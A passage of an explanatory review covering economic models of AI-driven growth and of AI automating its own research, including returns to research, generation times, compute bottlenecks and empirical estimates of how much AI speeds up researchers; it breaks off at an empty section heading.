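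Restrepo reaches a more definite answer by making everything depend on compute, the total computing power available. He assumes that AGI can do any kind of work, including physical work, with a finite amount of compute, and that compute grows without limit. He distinguishes work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy and food, from work that people value but growth doesn't require, such as crafts and hospitality. In his model, firms eventually automate all the essential work. People may still do some of the other work entirely themselves, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

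From then on, output grows as fast as compute, and a person's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them. If all human work is equivalent to 100 units of compute and computers supply another 100, workers receive half of all income. When computers supply 9,900 units, workers receive 1 per cent, although each earns the same as before. Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before AGI, but they no longer rise with the economy.

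This describes a world very far from today's. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second. By the brain estimates he cites, eight billion people together perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. Compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to equal human brainpower, and the labour share would become tiny only well after that. His growth result also takes the growth of compute as given. If the economy could use extra output to build more computers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth could be much faster.

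### Tools and agents

Applied models turn these theories into figures for particular years. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, written for the American research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work and do research. In Agent World, AI systems can also replace people completely, and each does the work of between one and ten. Apart from the AI workers, both economies use the same basic production function, with effective labour changing from

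A × (people) to A × (people + ω × AI agents),

where ω is the productivity of an agent relative to a person.

Nobody knows most of the quantities involved, so Sytsma ran the model many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster, with a median difference of 2.6 points. Its growth rate averaged about 4 to 6 per cent a year. That is surprisingly slow for an economy that can manufacture workers, given that Erdil and Besiroglu get 30 per cent from much the same idea.

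The supply of agents probably explains this. Sytsma found that the results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing can support and how much of its output the economy invests in computing. He varies the first by a factor of a thousand and the second from 0.3 to 10 per cent. In about 2 per cent of the runs, Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World because it had too little computing and its agents were inefficient. The price of computing falls by 15 per cent a year in the model, so a tenfold fall takes about 14 years, most of the period he studies.

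Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045 (elsewhere he puts it at three times or nearly four). But growing 3.8 percentage points faster for 20 years makes an economy only about twice as large. The average is higher because Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger in a few runs, so it is a poor guide to a typical run. Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts without disruption. He describes the result as an upper bound on the benefits, not as a prediction.

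### Anthropic's three scenarios

The AI company Anthropic has published a model with a much shorter horizon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out three possible paths for the American economy up to the start of 2030, without giving them probabilities. The model covers only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and leaves out advances in robots, so its AI falls short of AGI.

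| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of this use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
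| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The first three rows largely determine the effect on GDP. Their product, with the productivity gain expressed as a logarithm, is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, and so is the effect on GDP. These values for 2030 are assumptions, so the model can show what a given belief about AI implies, but not which belief is right.

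In the extreme scenario, much of the additional output comes from a capital stock 56 per cent larger than it would be without AI, while productivity is only 13 per cent higher. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not supply that much capital. They assume a larger supply because computing centres take only a year or two to build and attract investors from all over the world.

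Faster research contributes little by 2030, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent in the extreme scenario, partly because better ideas take decades to accumulate. The model also leaves out any effect of research on AI itself, and Korinek and colleagues say their figure is probably too low.

Almost all the gains in the extreme scenario go to the owners of capital. Total labour income is about the same as it would have been without AI, even though GDP is a third higher. Wages in cognitive jobs fall 11.5 per cent below their path without AI, while wages in other jobs rise 34 per cent above it. Overall unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent.

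The growth rate of 15.4 per cent is only about half the threshold for explosive growth, and about half the rate Epoch AI's GATE model gives for 2035. Korinek and colleagues use GATE as one comparison for this scenario and call it an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for a model that combines a technical process with an economic one. GATE's result probably depends heavily on when automation arrives, which was one of Erdil's reasons for not expecting such growth himself.

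### The $44 trillion economy

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the extreme result at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. He said American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, describes this as an AI-driven increase of almost 50 per cent.

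The figure is adjusted for inflation. A note on the model's public page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, gives GDP "at 2025 price levels". The economy would have grown to about $33.5 trillion anyway, and AI accounts for the remaining $11 trillion or so, which is the 32.4 per cent in the table.

Press accounts also made the scenario sound more extreme than it is. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks. In the technical report, AI can do about 80 per cent of cognitive work, but people use it for only 60 per cent of that, so it performs about half of all cognitive work.

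Clark seems to expect slower adoption. He told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that the technology would get "really, really good" but would spread through the economy more slowly than people think. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people used it for only 20 per cent of the tasks it could do, as in the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 would be roughly a tenth higher than without AI, rather than a third higher.

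## Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Most growth models take the quality of AI as given, or let it improve on a schedule that the modeller chooses. Models of an intelligence explosion instead derive AI quality from the research that AI systems do on their own successors. They mostly deal with software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind an AI system. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) explains that they focus on software because developers can use better software in research almost immediately, while better hardware usually has to wait years for factories.

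### When progress feeds itself

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time partly repeat one another's work, so Jones takes λ to be no higher than 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives

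growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β).

With a fixed number of researchers, growth in technology (A) slows as technology improves. A 1 per cent rise in A lowers its growth rate by β per cent, and 1 per cent more researchers raise it by λ per cent. These effects must cancel out for growth to stay steady, so each extra 1 per cent of researchers can support λ/β per cent more technology. This ratio is the return to research, which Erdil and Besiroglu estimate at 0.32 for the American economy.

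To apply the equation to AI, economists let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it does with a given amount of computing. If AI does all the research, then, as Ord sets out, the research labour is

L = C × A,

where C is the computing power available. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, progress speeds up when λ is greater than β, meaning the return to research is above 1. It continues at a steady rate when λ equals β and slows down when λ is smaller. With a return above 1, doubling the number of AI researchers eventually more than doubles efficiency, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers again.

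Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research group, uses round numbers to illustrate how growth accelerates when doubling inputs more than doubles output. A system with 200 units of input produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1 per cent. When its inputs have doubled to 400, its output has quadrupled to 80, and it reinvests 8 units, or 2 per cent of its inputs. At 800 units of input, growth is 4 per cent. If output had only doubled each time inputs doubled, growth would have stayed at 1 per cent.

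The next table applies the AI equation to three cases. In each, β is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research (λ/β) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Overall exponent of A (1 + λ − β) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Efficiency after 1 year (start = 1) | 2.7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| After 2 years | 6.2 | 9 | 18 |
| After 3 years | 13 | 27 | 217 |
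| After 4 years | 23 | 81 | about 38,000 |

The three cases would be hard to tell apart from one year's data, but by the fourth year they differ by a factor of more than a thousand. In the fastest case, efficiency reaches infinity after about 4.5 years. The formula used for Roodman's curve gives this time as 1 / (0.2 × 1.10), with λ − β = 0.2 in place of B and 1.10 as the current growth rate.

The predicted time to the singularity also depends on what "current growth rate" means. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and λ − β is 0.39. If 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the initial growth rate, the singularity comes after 16.7 months. If it is the time the first doubling actually takes, with growth already speeding up, the singularity comes after 19 months.

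### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject use the letter r for different things. Ord uses it for the overall exponent, 1 + λ − β, which gives the AI equation the general form dA/dt = kAʳ. Chan and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Forethought use it for the return to research, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because growth accelerates when either is above 1, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the exponent is 1.3 and the return to research is 2.

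The return to research shows whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. Li and colleagues relate the two quantities by

λ − β = β × (λ/β − 1),

so the same return produces faster acceleration when β is larger. A return of 1.4 gives a singularity after about 4.5 years in the table, where β is 0.5. If β were 1 and the return were still 1.4, the singularity would come after 2.3 years.

"Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the term only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use it whenever AI compresses years of advances into months or less, which could happen without a singularity.

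### Very fast progress that slows down

How far AI gets depends on more than acceleration. Forethought also asks how suddenly AI takes over the research, how much faster progress is immediately afterwards, how fast it eventually becomes and where it levels off.

The initial jump in research capacity could be large. According to Chan and colleagues, once AI systems can do expert-level research at about today's running costs, one leading company's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers.

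Suppose automation raises research labour a hundredfold, λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7. Progress becomes ten times as fast, since 100^0.5 is 10, but then slows because λ is less than β. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would now rise more than 300-fold in the first year. Growth would fall back to its original rate after about four years, and by then efficiency would have risen 100,000-fold.

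Returns to research below 1 therefore rule out sustained acceleration, but not several years of extraordinary progress. The equation accounts for only one of the four frictions that Chan and colleagues describe, diminishing returns. It leaves out research's need for computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that take time, such as training a new model. Any of these could make the initial jump much smaller than tenfold.

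### The time between one AI and the next

In Jones's equation, progress is continuous, so every AI researcher works better as soon as efficiency rises. Real AI systems improve in steps, when a new version replaces an old one. Ord calls the time each step takes the "generation time". His main result is that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

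If every round of improvement takes at least a month, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². If growth is continuous (dA/dt = A², with time in years), A reaches infinity after one year. But if each round takes a year, A is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. A eventually overtakes every exponential but is never infinite.

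Continuous models can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, though only within a narrow range. Ord's example is dA/dt = A × log(A), which could describe a population of AI researchers who each become slightly more productive as their numbers grow. If A went from 10 to 100 in the first year, it would reach 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. Duplicated effort or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of this range. But when improvement comes in rounds of fixed length, growth faster than exponential never produces a singularity. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a continuous equation in which research always depends on the AI that existed a fixed time earlier.

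The effect on a forecast may nevertheless be small at first. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can currently take three months or more. If AI researchers in the table's fastest case improve only once every three months, and efficiency grows at a constant rate in between, it rises about 7,500-fold in four years, compared with 38,000-fold in the continuous model. After five years, when the continuous model has broken down, efficiency has risen about 19 billion-fold. The three-month delay removes the singularity but postpones most of the growth by only about half a year.

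Those enormous figures depend on each round bringing a bigger improvement than the last. In the final three months of the fifth year, efficiency rises about 1,500-fold. If research stopped producing ever larger improvements, the limit on generation time would matter much more.

Ord considers it quite plausible that each round would instead bring a roughly constant percentage gain. Progress would then accelerate while AI was shortening the rounds. Once AI could shorten them no further, progress would settle into exponential growth at a faster rate than before. For example, if each round raised efficiency by a third, four rounds a year would give about 3.2-fold annual growth, and twelve would give about 32-fold. Eventually, efficiency would approach a ceiling and growth would slow towards zero. Limits of computer chips, a lack of suitable training data or limits of the current approach to AI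 might set that ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself.

Under Ord's full theorem for improvement in rounds, there is a singularity if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity, even if the gains get smaller. In one of his examples with a singularity, round n lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. If the first round took a year, the singularity would come after about a century, and after a trillion rounds A would have gained only about 28. In another example, round n lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, add up to infinity. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic its growth is.

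Rising growth rates also wouldn't be enough to identify a coming singularity. Ord imagines an intelligence measure that grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinite in a finite time. Ord recommends tracking generation times directly, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them. Doubling times are not a substitute, because they can shrink towards zero even when every generation takes equally long.

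### More labour or better minds

Ord also objects to the name of these models. When A stands for efficiency, a rise in A means the same computers can run more AI labour, not that the AI becomes more intelligent. He calls the result an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent, and the fastest path would presumably combine both kinds of improvement.

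Economists have a practical reason to model efficiency rather than intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed scale, and the choice of scale can determine whether progress looks linear or exponential. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs' odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially.

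On some scales, capability could even reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes becomes infinite once it stops making mistakes on the tasks in a test. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or be unable to learn from experience.

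Efficiency gives a lower bound only if AI can already do everything that research requires. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops this assumption. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

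In this model, a 1 per cent rise in technology increases the AI labour from each unit of computing by η per cent, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. An explosion requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If η is 1, the first condition is the familiar λ > β. The second is about capability, which Tadepalli defines as the share of tasks that AI can do.

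Making AI more efficient can't substitute for expanding the range of tasks it can do, or vice versa. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and AI can do all but a tenth of the tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research could be at most 100 times as productive as with people alone. If the human share fell to a hundredth, the limit would rise to 10,000. But if AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, developers would have to spread the same computing power over all of them, and the supply of AI labour would not grow.

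In Tadepalli's model, λ > β is therefore not sufficient on its own, because the human share of research must also shrink fast enough. But the model drops the common requirement that research be fully automated. When Tadepalli ran it with values drawn from the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the runs, a figure that Tadepalli says is not a probability.

The original objection still partly applies, because within each task the model treats better work as equivalent to more work. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which may limit progress even if AI can do all the thinking.

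### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

If computing power is fixed, all the acceleration has to come from software. But AI could also design better chips, and a larger economy could afford more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where advances and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research.

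Growth is explosive in their model if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. They use "explosive" to mean faster than exponential, not above 30 per cent.

An example shows how feedback loops can together accelerate growth even if none could do so alone. Suppose the return to research is 0.6 in software and 0.5 in chip technology. A 1 per cent rise in AI research labour eventually improves software by 0.6 per cent and chips by 0.5 per cent. Since AI labour depends on both, it rises by a further 1.1 per cent, which is more than the initial rise, so growth accelerates. If the resulting increase in output also paid for 0.2 per cent more chips, the further rise would be 1.3 per cent.

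Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research, together with only 5 per cent automation in other sectors, led to a singularity within six years.

The six-year figure depends on strong assumptions. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, so it doesn't predict when AI will achieve this. Returns to research must also remain high enough as the easiest discoveries run out. And by Ord's theorem, a model with a minimum generation time can't reach a singularity, though its growth might still be very fast. Davidson and colleagues do consider tasks that are hard to automate, and find that these don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. This requirement is close to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

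Forethought has roughly estimated, for each loop, the probability that progress would accelerate after AI had fully automated the relevant work. These estimates ignore regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | What AI does | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and ways of using models | about 50% | |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and methods of making them | about 65% | about 75% with software |
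| Chip production | Builds more chips, using robots and automated factories | about 80% | about 90% with both other loops |

Forethought gives software a near-even chance of acceleration because it puts the return to research there at around 1, possibly slightly higher. For chip technology, it starts from an estimate of about 5. It lowers this to 3 because thinking is only one input to hardware research, then doubles it to 6 because better chips also allow more capable AI. Finally, it reduces the estimate to about 4 to account for the easy improvements running out. Each step is a judgement, and some experts think chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, so Forethought gives only a 65 per cent chance of acceleration despite an estimate far above 1.

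For chip production, Forethought uses the argument from the growth models with manufactured workers. Robots that build robots and chip factories give a return of 1. Better robots would raise this return, and scarce raw materials could lower it.

Forethought combines the loops by adding their returns, as in the example of software and chips. If the first two loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be 82.5 per cent, more than the 75 per cent Forethought gives for the pair. The lower figure makes sense if the loops tend to fail together. For example, if extra intelligence did little to help research, all three loops would be weaker.

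The feedback loops that Forethought thinks are most likely to accelerate also start more slowly. Ord estimates that developing a better way to train a model takes months, while developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades. Faster research might shorten both, but if an explosion depended on new chips, each generation of technology would at first take much longer to develop than if it needed only new software.

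## Measuring how strongly AI speeds up AI research

If AI did all the research and nothing else held it back, a return to research above 1 would be enough to make progress accelerate. While people still do much of the work, a forecaster also needs to know how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors try to estimate this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even with fixed numbers of researchers and computers.

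### Three links in a loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback loop into three links. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Each link has an elasticity, and progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of AI capabilities to algorithmic efficiency) > 1.

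Algorithmic efficiency here means training efficiency, which triples when developers need only a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Research effort combines human researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One study of language models from 2012 to 2023 found that efficiency roughly tripled each year. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research effort also tripled each year, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

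They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of 37 benchmarks into one score. Across models, 1 per cent more training compute goes with about 0.065 more points on the index, and they assume that 1 per cent better algorithms would have the same effect. This gives an elasticity of 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Rescaling the index would change the 6.5, but it would also change the middle term in inverse proportion, so the product would stay the same.

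With values of 1 and 6.5, the middle term has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent. At that threshold, AI that is one point more capable raises research effort by 15 per cent. This eventually makes algorithms 15 per cent more efficient, which adds 15 × 0.065, or about one more point, to the index.

### Is one point worth 15 per cent?

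Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the switch had made its research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has published such a measurement, so Cunningham and colleagues compare models further apart. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded, whereas reaching the threshold of 15 per cent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

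Nine per cent is probably too high an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and Anthropic's staff gave it for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The figure also covers only people's work. If salaries make up a third of research costs, which is roughly their share in one estimate of the cost of training models, making people four times as productive would raise total research effort by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

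But the gain per point may have risen recently. If the first eight points had brought no gain, each of the last eight would have been worth 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, but might in the near future.

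The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. The next table shows the threshold for the other rates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues collected, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
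| Initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| Initial training, 2012–2023 (used above) | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

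Company spending offers a rough check that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, one more index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the benefit to its research as a whole is that percentage times the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers. For the benefit to reach 15 per cent, the company would have to spend at least half its research budget on them. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments. The 15 to 30 per cent range is weak evidence because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

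### What researchers report and what tests find

Most of the evidence on how much AI helps researchers comes from the researchers themselves. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about both the speed and the value of their work. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but matters little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Over the same 16 index points, that increase in value would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

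Even these lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and keen users of AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about its earlier research, such as a 2025 trial in which developers overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value in answer to two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

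Randomised trials don't rely on self-reported speedups, but they have other problems. In the 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent, according to Dubach. A follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks found that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for returning participants and 4 per cent for new ones, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. Many developers were declining to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The follow-up therefore probably missed some of the work where AI helps most. In a February update, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

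AI companies can also count what their agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

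Anthropic's automation index for its own research divides the work into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it and rates how far AI has automated it, as Tadepalli describes. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Such an index shows how widely researchers use AI, but is a much weaker measure of how quickly research advances. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

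A more independent test uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In an April note, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in less than two years. In a July note, METR (2026) used the contest to define an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same speed-up. The agent is the better buy only on budgets below that amount. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars. According to The Decoder, people had put in work worth about $250,000 in total, and METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

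Waiting for AI progress itself to speed up gives forecasters a late signal, because the speed-up appears only once the more capable models exist. The signal is also ambiguous, because extra computing power can produce the same acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd makes this point about one recent jump in benchmark results. He also suggests watching the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly compared with the supply of chips. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

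### A second calibration

Tadepalli uses different data and finds an explosion more plausible. In this model, an explosion requires AI both to become more efficient and to learn to do a growing share of research tasks, and each has its own return.

The efficiency return is 1.07. Tadepalli estimates that the amount of AI work a given computer can do has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The 2.5-fold figure combines four estimates, which range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold. Other studies of returns to software research, in fields such as computer chess, image recognition and language models, have central estimates between about 0.8 and 4.

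Tadepalli estimates the capability return at 3.45, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and none longer. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to better software. If research tasks vary in length like the 96 tasks METR uses, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could still do. Better software alone would then cut the human-only share of research by more than two-thirds a year.

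This capability estimate may be too high. AI fails about half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and OpenAI's figures suggest that agents often need help even on tasks they complete. Research also includes choosing a direction and judging results, which may not resemble METR's tasks, however long those tasks are.

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency is the more likely obstacle because it has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

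These results are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues because the two analyses address different questions. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether each improvement in AI is already large enough to produce the next, while Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if efficiency and automation kept advancing at recent rates. A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself today could become strong enough as AI does more of the work of AI research.

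### Experiments need computing power

Neither calibration shows whether adding researchers, human or AI, would help much without more computers for their experiments. Experiments already use most of the computing power. By one estimate, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models.

How much AI speeds up AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while computing power stays fixed. If the elasticity is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If it is 0.5, research effort less than doubles, no matter how many AI researchers are added.

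Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gives an elasticity above 1, which means the two are substitutes. A second model, which accounts for the scale of the leading AI systems, gives an elasticity below 1, which means they are complements. Which model is right depends largely on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments or have to test ideas at close to full size, and data on four companies' past hiring and spending isn't enough to determine this.

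Training compute may be a limit as well. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that new algorithms bring larger efficiency gains in larger models. By figures that Tadepalli cites, algorithmic changes between 2012 and 2023 raised efficiency nearly 7,000-fold at the largest scale, but only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula,

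capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T,

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more.

They reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected more computing power each year. If computing power stopped growing, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how quickly they would succeed, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide. Chan and colleagues judge that AI research could overcome frictions such as diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

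### How many researchers can work at once

Even with enough computers, a very large research workforce might have trouble dividing up the work. The Jones equation allows for duplicated effort, but it still lets progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers can't speed up progress without limit. A robot factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

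Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, 10,000 times as many researchers would make progress 100 times as fast. But if existing tools let only 100 times as many work usefully at once, progress becomes only 10 times as fast, and the rest add nothing. Better tools, such as accurate simulators or software that coordinates teams of agents, raise the limit.

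The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growth in AI researchers, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

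One reply is that AI researchers are easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code, experiment logs and everything they know without years of training. Trammell agrees that this could raise the limit by a large amount once, but a growing population of AI researchers could still reach the new limit later. AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, such as through better judgement about which ideas to pursue. At present, copies of the same model tend to approach problems in similar ways, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

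By Trammell's argument, even a return to research above 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how fast the limit rises, which nobody has measured.

### Good at optimising, less good at the rest

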